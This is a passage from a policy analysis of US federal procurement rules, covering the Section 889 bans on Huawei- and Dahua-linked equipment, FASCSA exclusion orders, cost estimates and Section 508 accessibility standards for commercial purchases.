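The camera meets the component test if the door opens when the system recognizes a face, because the system cannot work without it. If a badge opens the door and the camera only films the lobby, the seller might argue that the camera is an extra. But Part A refers to a component of "any system", and the cameras and their recorder are themselves a video system that is useless without cameras. On the plain words, the seller can't avoid the ban by describing the camera as a small part of a bigger product. There is some room to disagree because the current text doesn't define "system", but the same proposal would add a definition.

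Neither exception helps. The camera is not a connecting service, and it can see the very images it transmits.

So the sale is illegal, but it may go unnoticed. Under the current rules, a company does not have to make a reasonable inquiry before representing that it will not provide covered equipment (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*). A seller that trusts the brand on the box can therefore make a false statement in good faith. This also makes a false-claims suit difficult, because the government would have to show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it.

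If a technician later finds Dahua's software on the camera, the one-day deadline starts. The distributor that supplied the cameras should have the same clause in its contract, so if it finds out first, it must tell the seller. Each company in the supply chain must pass on what it discovers, but nothing is reported if none of them checks.

### Banned equipment that stayed on sale

The example is close to what happened. TechCrunch reported in December 2021 that at least three federal agencies had bought surveillance equipment from Lorex, which Dahua owned at the time. The report drew on purchasing records that TechCrunch had examined with the trade publication IPVM. The amounts were small, but Part A had been in force for more than two years, and Dahua's ownership of Lorex was public.

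The inspector general of GSA carried out a broader check in a July 2023 audit, *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk of Unauthorized Surveillance by Foreign Adversaries*. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which companies list commercial products at agreed prices and any agency can order them.

The auditors found that it was not enough for GSA to rely on contractors to certify their own compliance and on an automated search to remove banned items from the catalog. GSA had not at first looked for products from the named companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, so a search for "Dahua" could miss a brand like Lorex. It had also taken too little action against contractors that repeatedly broke the rules, and it had no process for warning agencies that had already bought banned items.

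The catalog audit shows that the clause needed active enforcement. Every schedule contractor was under the ban, and GSA had legal grounds to act against any that violated it. But GSA lacked both a reliable way to learn what each product contained and the will to penalize sellers it had already caught. An audit of catalogs cannot measure how much banned equipment ended up in federal buildings, or how much more there would have been without Part A.

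### Letting officials choose the names

Congress has to pass a new law each time it wants to ban another company by name. In December 2018 it tried to create a faster method with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets officials ban a supplier or product by order.

Regulators described the procedure in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023). A Federal Acquisition Security Council, with members from seven departments and agencies and a chair from the Office of Management and Budget, examines a supplier. It can act on a referral from a member, a request from a government body or credible information from a private source. If it recommends a ban, the decision goes to one or more of three officials:

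- the Secretary of Homeland Security, for civilian agencies;
- the Secretary of Defense, for the Defense Department and most national security systems;
- the Director of National Intelligence, for the intelligence agencies and systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of new purchases, and a removal order requires agencies to take the product off their existing systems. The act gives the supplier notice of the recommendation and a chance to oppose it, and the supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Kaspersky had no comparable chance to respond before Congress voted to ban its software.

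By submitting an offer, a seller represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and is not providing anything covered by an applicable order. During the contract, it must check the government's online list for new orders at least every three months and report within three business days if it finds that it has delivered or used a banned item. A seller that can't comply may disclose the problem in its offer, and the agency then decides whether to seek a waiver or choose another seller.

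Regulators applied all this to commercial products through the same determination they had used for the earlier bans. This time no official had yet issued an order, so the regulators found an "unacceptable level of risk" in products that nobody had identified, though any order would itself follow a finding of risk. The Council decided once, in advance, that the restrictions would apply to commercial products from every supplier officials might name later, so officials do not need another determination when they ban a new company.

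Regulators estimated that the 2023 rule would cost about $105 million a year, at a time when the list companies had to search was still empty. Unlike the Kaspersky estimate, this one includes the time companies spend learning the rules, searching the list and checking their supply chains.

The new method was slower than legislation. The security council issued its procedures in 2021, the contract clauses followed in 2023, and the first published order came in September 2025, nearly seven years after the act. The Kaspersky ban had gone from directive to statute in three months. The Director of National Intelligence issued the order against Acronis AG, which Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) describes as a Swiss cybersecurity and data protection company. The order bars the intelligence agencies from buying or using the company's products.

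*First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* quotes the government's online entry as covering Acronis and its affiliates "doing business under various names". The National Law Review noted that the order gives no reason. A court could judge the Kaspersky ban against a public record of what Congress feared, but Acronis's competitors and customers have no such record for this order, so they can't tell which other suppliers might raise the same concern.

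The effects went beyond the intelligence agencies. Contractors may not supply Acronis products to any agency that is subject to the order or has otherwise adopted it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Within days, GSA announced that it had removed the company's products. The rewritten Part 40 directs agencies that run shared contracts, such as the schedules, to apply the orders of all three officials to the basic contract. An order meant for intelligence agencies can therefore remove a product from a catalog that every agency uses.

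No second public order appears to have followed by late 2026. There may be non-public orders, because the 2023 rule allows for rare orders that appear only in a solicitation. Congress has continued to name companies itself, including TikTok's owner ByteDance and, for defense purchases, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

Under the codified FAR, the three bans compare as follows:

| | Kaspersky | Section 889 Part A | FASCSA orders |
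|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the supplier | Congress | Congress; the Secretary of Defense can add some Chinese suppliers | One of three officials, on a council's recommendation |
| Statement with the offer | None | Yes, with no inquiry required | Yes, after a reasonable inquiry |
| Deadline for first report | 3 business days (1 before December 2023) | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| Applies to commercial and COTS items | Yes | Yes | Yes |

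### Where the clauses are now

The rewrite of the FAR gathers these bans in Part 40, where the interim text that agencies have adopted lists eight prohibitions, including older ones on dealings with Iran and Sudan. According to the copy posted by the Department of Energy (2026), contracting officers put provision 52.240-90 in all solicitations and clause 52.240-91 in all solicitations and contracts. The bans therefore apply to commercial purchases, whereas a nearby section on protecting contractors' information systems exempts off-the-shelf items.

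As with Part 12, the older text remains in the codified FAR, which still contained the Kaspersky subpart in March 2026. The Defense Department also keeps its own section on Part A. *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), from Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy, sets out that section together with an earlier defense-only restriction.

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council proposed a permanent version, which would renumber the provision as 52.240-2 and the clause as 52.240-3. It would also replace the interim rules on Section 889, nearly seven years after the Part A interim rule. The provision and clause would both apply to commercial and COTS purchases, and the product bans would still flow down to commercial subcontracts.

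The paperwork notice for the proposal, the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), estimates 19,894 respondents and 213,987 hours a year. The estimate covers Kaspersky, Section 889, FASCSA orders and new rules on sensitive government information, so it doesn't show how many hours the product bans alone would require.

Some of the changes would relax the bans' reporting and paperwork requirements. Sellers would have 72 hours to report under every prohibition, instead of one business day for Part A. They would also stop making separate statements about Section 889 in their annual registration. Instead, they would represent compliance by submitting an offer, unless they disclosed a problem.

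Other changes would tighten the rules. "Critical technology" would mean any technology without which a system cannot adequately function. That definition is far broader than the export-control lists and nearly the same as the test for an essential component. A seller would also have to make a reasonable inquiry before representing that its products comply with Part A.

The inquiry requirement answers part of the inspector general's criticism, because a company could no longer certify its products without checking its own records. But Cassidy and colleagues explain that the inquiry covers only accessible information the company already has, and requires no internal or outside audit. A seller would have to notice a Dahua invoice in its files. But if the invoice, the box and the manual all show only the American brand, the seller could make the inquiry, find nothing and deliver the camera.

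## Bans on what the seller itself uses: Section 889 Part B

Since August 13, 2020, Part B of Section 889 has barred agencies from entering into, extending or renewing a contract with an entity that uses covered equipment, even if that use has nothing to do with federal work. The covered equipment is the same as in Part A. An agency therefore could not buy the door-entry system from a company that uses Huawei routers in its own offices, even if every part of the system came from an approved supplier.

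Most procurement conditions concern what a company delivers or how it does the government's work. Part B uses the prospect of federal sales to change how a company runs the rest of its business. Many possible conditions on AI developers would have to work the same way, because a developer's precautions against model theft and its testing of unreleased models are not features of the copy an agency buys. Part B is the closest precedent for such conditions because it already binds sellers of ordinary commercial products, including off-the-shelf ones. It is an easier case, though, because a company only has to find out who made its equipment, and nobody has to judge whether the company behaves responsibly.

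In the first Part B rule, published in July 2020, regulators explained why the ban covers a seller's whole business. They said that banned equipment could let outsiders take sensitive data from a contractor's systems, and that a disruption of those systems could disrupt the agencies that rely on them. They added that contractors might not consider national security when they choose equipment for themselves. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020), a summary published alongside the rule, describes it as a measure to protect government information and computer systems. These are good reasons to worry about a company that handles agency data and much weaker reasons to worry about one that sells an agency chairs, but Part B treats the two alike.

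### What counts as use

An agency may not contract with "an entity that uses any equipment, system, or service that uses" covered equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, or as critical technology. Because the phrase repeats "uses", the ban also covers a company that owns nothing made by Huawei but relies on a service that depends on Huawei equipment.

Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022) gives the example of a contractor with an office in Thailand that uses Huawei equipment. Agencies may not contract with that company, however compliant the rest of it is. Suppose the company sells accounting software and the office has never worked on a federal contract. How clearly Part B applies depends on what the office has:

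- **Its own Huawei router.** This is plainly use.
- **A Huawei router that belongs to the landlord.** This is probably use. In July 2020 regulators asked the public how much control companies had over equipment that they use "within meaning of the statute" but that someone else provides, and they gave landlords as an example.
- **An internet provider whose network runs on Huawei equipment.** On the regulators' reading, this can be use too, because Section 889's exception for connecting services such as roaming protects only services that an agency buys. A contractor that relies on the same kind of connection has no exception.
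- **A Hikvision camera in the lobby.** This may not count, because a camera in a private office may not meet the purpose test for Hikvision equipment.
- **An employee's own Huawei phone.** The 2020 rules do not settle this. Under a rule that the FAR Council proposed in June 2026, an employee's use of personal equipment would not in itself be use by the company.

The same proposal would exclude commercial sales, maintenance, testing and warranty services from the meaning of "use", according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026). Repairing Huawei equipment for private customers would then not by itself disqualify a company from federal business.

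Part B restricts making, extending and renewing contracts, so it does not automatically end an existing contract. If the software company discovers the router during a contract, it must report the discovery within one business day. The agency then cannot exercise an option to extend the contract until the company stops using the router or obtains a waiver. The ban also covers micro-purchases.

### What a company must check before it answers

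Sellers must represent whether they use covered equipment or services. They may answer "does not" if a reasonable inquiry finds no such use. The inquiry covers only information "in the entity's possession" about who produced or provided the equipment or services the seller uses, and it does not require an audit. The inquiry now proposed for Part A is also limited to information in the seller's possession and requires no audit.

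At first, every seller had to answer with each offer. A second interim rule, published in the Federal Register in August 2020, let sellers answer once a year in the government's registration system, starting October 26. A company that answers "does not" can skip the question in individual offers, but one that answers "does", or has not yet given an annual answer, must answer it with each offer.

The question covers any use of covered equipment, including uses outside the ban, which is limited to substantial or essential components and critical technology. A company may therefore have to answer "does" even though its use is legal. It must then name the producer, describe the equipment and explain anything that might make the use permissible.

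The inquiry standard works fairly well for equipment that a company buys itself, because the company should have an invoice for its router and can read the label. The standard works badly for services, because a customer rarely has records of what its internet provider has installed. If nothing in the Bangkok office's files identifies the provider's equipment, the company can truthfully report that its inquiry found no use. The second "uses" in the statute makes the ban very broad as written, but companies therefore have little duty to investigate the services it covers.

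Agencies do little to make up for this. Contracting officers may rely on a "does not" answer unless they have reason to question it. An officer buying accounting software from a company in Ohio will seldom have reason to ask about a router the company uses in Bangkok.

Requiring companies to trace every service back to its equipment would have found more banned equipment, but many small companies could not have afforded it. Regulators acknowledged in July 2020 that some small businesses lack the resources to update their supply chains and information systems efficiently. The standard they chose costs less because it lets companies remain unaware of some of the banned equipment they use.

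### Two kinds of waiver

Congress gave agencies a way to ease companies into compliance. For two years, the head of an agency could grant a one-time waiver in an individual case. The company had to supply:

- a compelling justification for needing more time;
- a full inventory of covered equipment and services in its supply chain;
- a plan to phase them out.

The agency also needed a senior official responsible for supply-chain risk and had to take part in a system for sharing information about such risks. Before granting the waiver, it had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), confirm that the office had no information suggesting a material increase in the risk to national security, and then give 15 days' notice. It had to notify Congress within 30 days after granting the waiver. In an emergency, it could skip the advance consultation and notice.

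A company could not count on getting such a waiver, even with a good plan. Regulators expected the process to take at least a few weeks, and told agencies that they could reasonably choose a seller that did not need a waiver. A waiver from one agency also did not bind another. A company with banned equipment would often lose the sale in a competitive market.

The power to grant these waivers expired on August 13, 2022. Since then, only the Director of National Intelligence has been able to waive Part B, and must first find that a waiver is in the national security interests of the United States. The director's power has no end date, although the director can set one for an individual waiver.

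The Defense Department obtained a director's waiver almost immediately. Ellen Lord, then the department's head of acquisition, said it covered purchases such as food, clothing, maintenance services and non-electronic construction materials, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). It did not cover major weapons systems or the work that supports them. The waiver initially ran until September 30, 2020, and the director then extended it for two years. Inside Defense reported that the extension still covered only "low-risk, high-volume items", and that the department was not seeking waivers for other categories.

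Unlike the waivers that agencies could grant, the defense waiver covered types of purchase, so a clothing supplier could keep its Huawei routers without asking for individual permission. It also shows that officials could sort purchases by risk. Only weeks earlier, regulators had applied Part B to all commercial purchases in one determination because they considered the risk unacceptable. The director accepted that risk for two years for defense purchases such as food and clothing.

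The State Department also had a waiver. In an undated message to members of Humentum, an association of aid organizations, Cynthia Smith wrote that the department was asking for six more years and planned to have the waiver also cover the organizations that carry out its programs. Aid work is a natural candidate for a waiver because local offices may have no network available without the banned equipment.

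There appears to be no public total of the waivers that agencies granted before August 2022. The rule required agencies to notify Congress and intelligence officials, but not to publish their decisions. In 2020 regulators assumed 20,000 waiver requests when estimating the paperwork, and admitted they had no data to support the number.

### Why the ban stops at the prime contractor

A prime contractor must pass Part A down to its subcontractors, but not Part B. Regulators explained in July 2020 that the statute requires this difference. Part B forbids an agency to "enter into a contract" with an entity that uses covered equipment, and the agency contracts only with the prime contractor. Part A forbids the agency to obtain certain equipment, which a supplier at any level could introduce into what the agency buys.

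Agencies often buy commercial software through resellers. The reseller signs the contract, so Part B applies to the equipment the reseller uses. The company that wrote the software can use Huawei equipment throughout its business without affecting the sale, as long as the software complies with Part A.

Part B still reaches some suppliers indirectly. If a prime contractor runs its business on a supplier's hosting service that depends on ZTE equipment, the contractor is using a service that uses covered equipment. Regulators told companies to consider such relationships in their inquiries. The supplier has no duty to change anything, but it might lose the customer.

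The duty to report does pass down to subcontractors. In their cost estimate, regulators described the duty as applying when any entity in the supply chain is found to use covered equipment. On that reading, a subcontractor might have to report equipment that it is still allowed to use.

Under the 2020 rules, "offeror" means only the entity that signs the contract. In July 2020 the FAR Council announced that it was considering extending Part B to the offeror's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates if they were "domestic concerns". The change would have taken effect by August 13, 2021.

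Regulators appear never to have adopted the extension. They left it out of the August 2020 rule. In May 2026, the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2026) described a representation that still covered only the offeror. Wiley's summary of the June 2026 proposal does not mention the extension either.

This leaves a large gap. If the Bangkok office is a branch of the software company, the company uses the router and agencies may not contract with it. If the office is a separate subsidiary with its own network, the parent company can probably answer that it "does not" use the equipment. A group could also make its federal sales through one subsidiary that avoids the banned equipment, and change nothing in the rest of its business. The extension would have dealt with that arrangement for American affiliates, but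 it would not have covered the Bangkok subsidiary, because a Thai company is not a domestic concern.

It is also unclear whether regulators could have made the change without new legislation. They had excluded subcontractors because agencies do not contract with them, and the same is true of a seller's sister companies. Regulators might have argued that "entity" can mean a whole corporate group, but that would have been a new reading of the word.

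### How regulators arrived at $12 billion

To reach their July 2020 estimate of at least $12 billion for the public in the first year, and $2.4 billion in each later year, regulators valued each hour of a company's time at $94.76, based on a federal salary with an allowance for overhead. Their main figures were these:

| Activity | Assumption for the first year | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
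| Reading the rule | 20 hours for each of 387,967 registered vendors, plus 8 hours for each of 102,792 companies with awards | $813 million | $166 million |
| Training staff | 4 hours for each registered vendor | $147 million | $15 million |
| Making the representation | 3 hours for each of 378 offers by 102,792 companies | $11 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Reporting discoveries | 3 hours for each of 5 reports by 5,140 companies | $7.3 million | $3.6 million |
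| Conducting the inquiry | No reliable data | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Replacing equipment | No reliable data | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The representation accounts for 92 percent of the first-year total:

3 hours × $94.76 × 102,792 companies × 378 offers ≈ $11 billion

Regulators calculated the figure of 378 by dividing the average number of federal awards in a year, about 38.9 million, by the number of companies that won them. The figure therefore counts awards and leaves out losing offers, although losing sellers had to make the representation too. In August 2020, regulators assumed three offers for every award when they estimated the government's own workload. If they had used that assumption in July, the $11 billion would have become $33 billion.

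The three-hour assumption is a bigger problem, and it pushes the estimate the other way. At three hours an offer, the average company would spend 1,134 hours a year on this question, more than half of a full-time job. But the question is about the company's own equipment, so the answer will usually be the same from one offer to the next. If a company spent three hours on its first answer and five minutes on each of the other 377, the total would be about $335 million. Five minutes is only an illustration, but it shows that most of the $11 billion comes from assuming that companies would start again with every offer.

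The estimate for later years has a different fault. Regulators counted the cost of the representation only for the 26 percent of new entrants they expected to win a contract, or 20,623 companies. But the July rule required every seller to make the representation with every offer, in the second year as well as the first. On the regulators' own assumptions, the cost should have stayed near $11 billion a year instead of falling to $2.2 billion. They also assumed that each successful newcomer would make 378 offers, the same as an established contractor.

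The estimate of the government's costs has the same weakness as the estimate of the public's costs. Regulators arrived at $11 billion by assuming that an official would take three hours to review each representation, as long as the company would take to prepare it. In August they assumed five minutes to review an annual representation. At that rate, the reviews in the July estimate would have cost about $300 million.

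The estimate leaves out the cost of replacing equipment, which could easily have been the largest real cost. Regulators had almost no data on how much covered equipment companies owned or what it would cost to remove. They cited one industry figure, the Rural Wireless Association's estimate that Part B would affect at least a quarter of its carriers. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission estimated that reimbursing smaller US carriers for replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $5 billion. That was a separate program for a single industry, but it suggests that replacement costs were too large to leave out of the estimate.

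Regulators also left out the cost of preparing waiver requests. Elsewhere in the rule they allowed 160 hours for each of the 20,000 hypothetical requests, which would have added about $300 million at their hourly rate.

The $12 billion figure greatly overstates the likely cost of answering a question and omits the cost of changing a business so that it can answer "does not". It is therefore neither a minimum, despite the words "at least", nor a maximum.

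### How the estimate shrank

The rule behind the $11 billion figure lasted less than eleven weeks in its original form, from August 13, 2020, when Part B took effect, to October 26, when the annual representation became available. No company therefore spent a full year under the procedure whose cost regulators had estimated.

In the August 2020 rule, regulators assumed that an annual answer would take one hour. They expected only 20 percent of companies to be able to skip answering with each offer in the first year, which would save $2.2 billion. The other 80 percent would still have to answer each time, either because they used covered equipment or because they had not yet given an annual answer. Regulators subtracted $331 million for learning and completing the new form and reported a net saving of $1.6 billion, although the correct result is about $1.9 billion.

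Regulators' later estimates are far lower. In the May 2026 notice, they estimated that the paperwork for both parts of Section 889 takes 1,844,850 hours a year, compared with the July 2020 estimate of 116.6 million hours for the Part B representation alone. At the 2020 hourly rate, the new total is about $175 million a year. Part B's share is unknown because regulators had merged the paperwork estimates for Parts A and B, according to a separate Federal Register notice.

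Most of the drop comes from a lower estimate of the number of responses. Regulators now expect 990,206 responses a year from 987,978 companies and other respondents, almost exactly one each. If roughly 80 percent of contractors still had to answer with every offer, there would be tens of millions of responses. Regulators evidently believe that nearly everyone answers "does not" once a year and has nothing more to file.

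The June 2026 proposal would remove even that answer for most sellers. This presumably helps explain why regulators, in the Federal Register notice on the proposal's paperwork, estimated only 213,987 hours for all the Part 40 requirements combined.

The ban on using equipment such as Huawei routers stayed the same while the estimated paperwork fell by more than 98 percent between 2020 and May 2026, so most of the original estimate came from the way regulators asked the question. The cost of finding and replacing equipment may not have fallen, and regulators have not published a figure for it in any of these documents.

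### Did companies leave, and did anyone enforce the ban?

In July 2020, regulators predicted that some commercial sellers would leave the federal market. They thought the danger might be greatest in highly innovative fields such as digital services, where agencies had been trying to attract companies new to government work. They warned that in markets where the government is a small customer, every seller might leave and some agencies would be unable to meet their needs. They also expected prices to rise as competition fell and the remaining contractors passed on their costs.

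These predictions are plausible, since a company that earns 1 percent of its revenue from agencies might well give up those sales rather than replace the network in its Asian offices. Regulators asked companies whether Part B would affect how willing they were to sell to the government, but the answers could only have shown what companies expected to do.

Regulators have not followed up on the prediction in their later estimates. Neither of the 2026 paperwork notices includes a count of companies that left or a comparison of prices or competition before and after the ban. The growth from 387,967 registered vendors in 2020 to 987,978 respondents in 2026 does not show that nobody left, because the two figures may cover different kinds of organization and new registrations can hide departures. A useful study would compare companies that had a lot of covered equipment in 2020 with similar companies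 that had little, but nobody seems to have published one.

Weak evidence suggests that companies did not leave the federal market en masse. The Defense Department told Inside Defense in 2020 that, to its knowledge, it had not received and was not seeking waivers for further categories of purchase, which suggests that it did not yet expect serious shortages elsewhere. The largest American software and cloud companies also still sell to agencies, but they were the least likely to leave because they have a lot of federal revenue and large compliance departments. A small software company that decided never to bid would not appear in any contracting data.

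There is just as little evidence on enforcement. Regulators warned that an inaccurate representation is a breach of contract, which can lead to termination and financial penalties. Neither 2026 notice reports how many contracts agencies have ended, how many false answers they have found or whether any company has paid a settlement over Part B. Without such figures, no one can say how many of the annual "does not" answers are true.

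Violations of Part B are also harder to find than violations of Part A. An auditor can search a government catalog for a banned camera, or buy one and open it, but nobody outside the software company can easily inspect its router in Bangkok. A case would most likely come from an employee, because the False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The employee would still have to prove what the company knew, which is as difficult as it is under Part A. A company that made the required inquiry and found nothing in its records would have a good defense.

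The Part B rule does not appear to be final yet. In October 2022, Mayer Brown reported that regulators expected to issue a final version by November. They instead folded the subject into the June 2026 proposal, on which comments closed on July 23. The FAR Council gave no date for the final rules, although many people expected them to take effect in 2026, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

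## A standard placed on the buying agency: Section 508

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires each federal agency to make sure that people with disabilities can use the information technology that the agency develops, buys, maintains or uses. It doesn't ban any supplier or restrict the equipment a seller uses in its own offices. The law itself places no duty on the seller, but the requirement becomes part of the agency's specification, and the seller may lose the sale if its product falls short.

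Section 508 sets a performance standard, which mostly describes what a product must let people do and leaves the manufacturer to work out how. An agency can test for this, for instance by trying to operate a program without a mouse. Regulators brought the Kaspersky ban and Section 889 into commercial contracts by signing determinations and writing clauses, but Section 508 applies to the same purchases without a standard clause, and apparently without a determination.

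### What Congress changed in 1998

Congress first enacted Section 508 in 1986 to call for guidelines on buying accessible office equipment. In August 1998 it replaced that version with the text now in the U.S. Code, which requires agencies to give employees with disabilities access to information and data comparable to that of their colleagues. Agencies must do the same for members of the public with disabilities who seek information or services from them.

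Sellers would probably not know what "comparable access" meant if a contracting officer simply put it in a purchase order. Congress therefore told the Access Board, an independent federal agency devoted to accessibility, to write technical standards within 18 months. The FAR Council then had to incorporate them in the FAR within six months, and must do the same whenever the Board revises them. Congress didn't mention commercial purchases in its order to the Council.

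The U.S. Access Board published its standards in December 2000, ten months late. Its *Preamble to the Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards (Section 508)* (2000) records a dispute over how detailed they should be. The Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), a trade group, objected that many of the proposed standards dictated design and would hold back new technology. The Board loosened several of them but defended the detail. It said procurement officials had to be able to tell when a product complied, because people could bring complaints against agencies that failed to meet the standards.

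### How the 2001 rule reached sellers without a clause

Regulators incorporated the standards in April 2001, through the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulations; Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility* (2001). They wrote the rule as instructions to agency staff, who were to proceed as follows:

1. The official who needs the product identifies which accessibility standards apply to it.
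2. The official researches the market to find out which conforming products are on sale.
3. The official identifies any standards that the purchase need not meet, for example because no available product meets them.
4. The official writes the specifications and sends them with the purchase request, and the contracting office issues the solicitation.
5. If the offers contain new information, the agency may have to reconsider whether it needs an exception.

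For commercial purchases, section 12.202(d) of the FAR required the agency's requirements documents for information technology to comply with the applicable accessibility standards. The standards therefore reach the seller as part of the agency's description of the product. If an agency orders scheduling software that works with a screen reader (a program that reads the screen aloud), and the seller delivers software that doesn't, the seller has failed to supply what the agency ordered.

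In 2021 regulators changed "must comply with" to "shall identify" in the rule on how requirements documents treat accessibility standards, according to GSA's *Tabular Comparison of the Previous FAR Text Against the 2021 Update*. The new verb is more accurate, since only a product can meet a standard. Under another section, the agency must still ensure that the purchase itself meets the standards unless an exception or exemption applies.

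Agencies often order from shared catalogs, and Section 508 lets those catalogs include products that don't meet its standard. The contracting office must show which products the seller describes as compliant, and the agency placing an order must choose one that meets the standard or justify an exception. Under Section 889 Part A, by contrast, a company may not offer a banned camera in the catalog.

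Some commenters on the 2001 rule wanted a standard clause, warning that agencies would otherwise write their own and treat sellers inconsistently. Some procurement offices also wanted one because they had little experience with the new standards. The Council replied that it was still considering the question. Nineteen years later, regulators proposed an update in the Federal Register that again included no standard clause.

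The lack of a clause benefits sellers. They make no representation about accessibility in their annual registration, so they can't face a false-claims suit over a wrong answer there. Regulators said the 2001 rule imposed no paperwork requiring government approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the rule contained no private-sector mandate costing more than $100 million a year.

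But the commenters' warning has largely come true. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, added its own accessibility clauses to its FAR supplement. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, only 38 percent of agencies said they almost always include clauses holding vendors accountable for accessibility, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. GSA now recommends that every technology contract specify how the agency will test the product and require the vendor to fix defects at its own expense, two terms that a standard clause could have included from the start.

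### Did anyone ever make a determination?

Section 508's accessibility duty dates from 1998, after the 1994 law that created the default exemption for commercial purchases, and it has no clause overriding that exemption. Individuals can sue agencies under Section 508, but those suits provide remedies for the people affected, not the "criminal or civil penalties" that would have kept the law off the lists of inapplicable laws. If Section 508 is a procurement law under section 1906, the Council should have either listed it as inapplicable to commercial purchases or determined in writing that it should still apply.

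The Council does not appear to have done either. The preamble to the 2001 rule mentions no determination about commercial items, even though the rule amends the commercial part of the FAR. In the March 2020 proposal that led to the 2021 rule, regulators wrote that determinations under sections 1905 to 1907 "are not required", because the standards already applied to all purchases of information technology. That may explain why an update needed no determination, but it does not explain how the standards first came to apply to commercial purchases.

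The simplest explanation is that a law applies unless it is listed as exempt. The former statute on off-the-shelf items, reproduced in OpenJurist's *41 USC 431*, already contained this rule. Section 508 could therefore apply to commercial purchases even if the Council had forgotten about the exemption.

Regulators could also argue that Section 508 falls outside the exemption because it imposes requirements only on agencies, not on sellers. The argument isn't fully convincing, because section 1906 also covers laws that set purchasing policies and procedures, and Section 508 expressly governs what agencies procure.

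If the Council never made a determination, a software company could petition to have Section 508 listed as inapplicable to commercial purchases. The Council would almost certainly respond by making the determination, since Congress ordered it to put the standards in the FAR. Even a successful petition might achieve little, because Section 508 also covers the technology an agency uses and maintains. An agency that bought inaccessible software would still have to give its employees comparable access.

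### When no product meets every standard

Regulators expected in 2001 that many products would initially fail some of the accessibility standards, so an absolute rule would have stopped agencies from buying some kinds of software. They instead required agencies to meet only the standards that products on the market could meet in time for delivery.

ITAA did not want agencies to judge availability one standard at a time. The Access Board rejected ITAA's position because it would let an agency ignore every standard whenever no product met them all. In that situation, the agency has to buy the product that best meets the standards. Two organizations representing blind people wanted agencies to document any finding that conforming products were unavailable. The Board replied that the statute didn't require this, but regulators added the requirement to the FAR four months later.

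Suppose an agency needs a commercial program for scheduling appointments and finds three that do the job. To keep the example short, only three standards apply:

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images have text descriptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text contrasts enough with its background | Yes | No | Yes |
| A screen reader can identify every control | No | Yes | Yes |

No single program meets all three standards, though at least two programs meet each one. Read literally, the rule might therefore seem to require all three. The agency can't combine the best parts of each program, so it has to decide which one "best meets" the standards.

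Each program meets two of the standards, and the FAR doesn't rank them, so the agency has to consider how each defect would affect the people using the program. With program A, a blind employee could not tell which button cancels an appointment. With program B, an employee with poor eyesight would struggle to read the screen, although the computer's display settings might help. Program C leaves images undescribed. It is the best choice if its only images are a logo and some decorative icons, but it might be the worst if it uses floor plans to show visitors where to go.

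Under the 2021 text, the official who chooses C must describe the market research, list the requirements that C fails and explain the choice. The agency must also provide the missing information in another way, such as by writing directions to each room. Congress required such alternatives only where meeting the standards would be an undue burden, but regulators extended the requirement to cases where no fully conforming product is available.

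Suppose that C's maker adds the missing descriptions. The agency can no longer claim that no conforming product exists, so A and B lose their main route to a sale. This gives companies a reason to be the first to conform fully, but until one does, each only has to be less defective than its rivals.

The 2021 text may have weakened that incentive. Regulators replaced the condition that a product be available in time for delivery with the condition that it "best address the agency's needs". If C lacked a reporting feature that the agency wanted, the agency could now more easily argue for buying A despite its defect.

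### Exceptions to the standards

An agency need not meet a standard that would impose an undue burden, meaning significant difficulty or expense given the resources of the program making the purchase. The Social Security Administration asked the Access Board whether a conforming product would impose an undue burden if it cost 25 percent more, or whether the threshold was 10 or 50 percent. The Board refused to set a figure, because a large agency may easily afford a product that a small one cannot. An agency that relies on this exception must explain why in the purchase file and provide the information in another form.

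National security systems are exempt, but the exemption depends on what the system does, not on which agency owns it. It covers a computer that detects missile launches but not ordinary payroll or word-processing software, even at an intelligence agency.

The standards also don't cover technology that a contractor acquires only to carry out its work. If an agency hires a consulting firm to write a report, the firm can write it on inaccessible computers. Under Section 889 Part B, by contrast, the same firm could lose the contract because of a Huawei router in its office.

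Two narrower exceptions cover equipment controls in spaces that only maintenance staff visit and changes that would fundamentally alter a product. The Board's example of the second is a pocket-sized pager for law enforcement agents, which might no longer fit in a pocket if it had a large display.

Regulators also created a temporary exception for micro-purchases, which were then one-time purchases of up to $2,500, because the employees who made them could not realistically evaluate each product. The limit applied to the whole purchase, so an $1,800 software package still had to conform if it was part of a $3,000 order. Regulators set the exception to expire on January 1, 2003, because they expected almost all products to comply within two years and carry labels confirming it.

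### How an agency learns whether a product conforms

Agencies mostly rely on vendors' own reports. A vendor usually fills in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, stating how far its product meets each standard. The completed template is called an accessibility conformance report.

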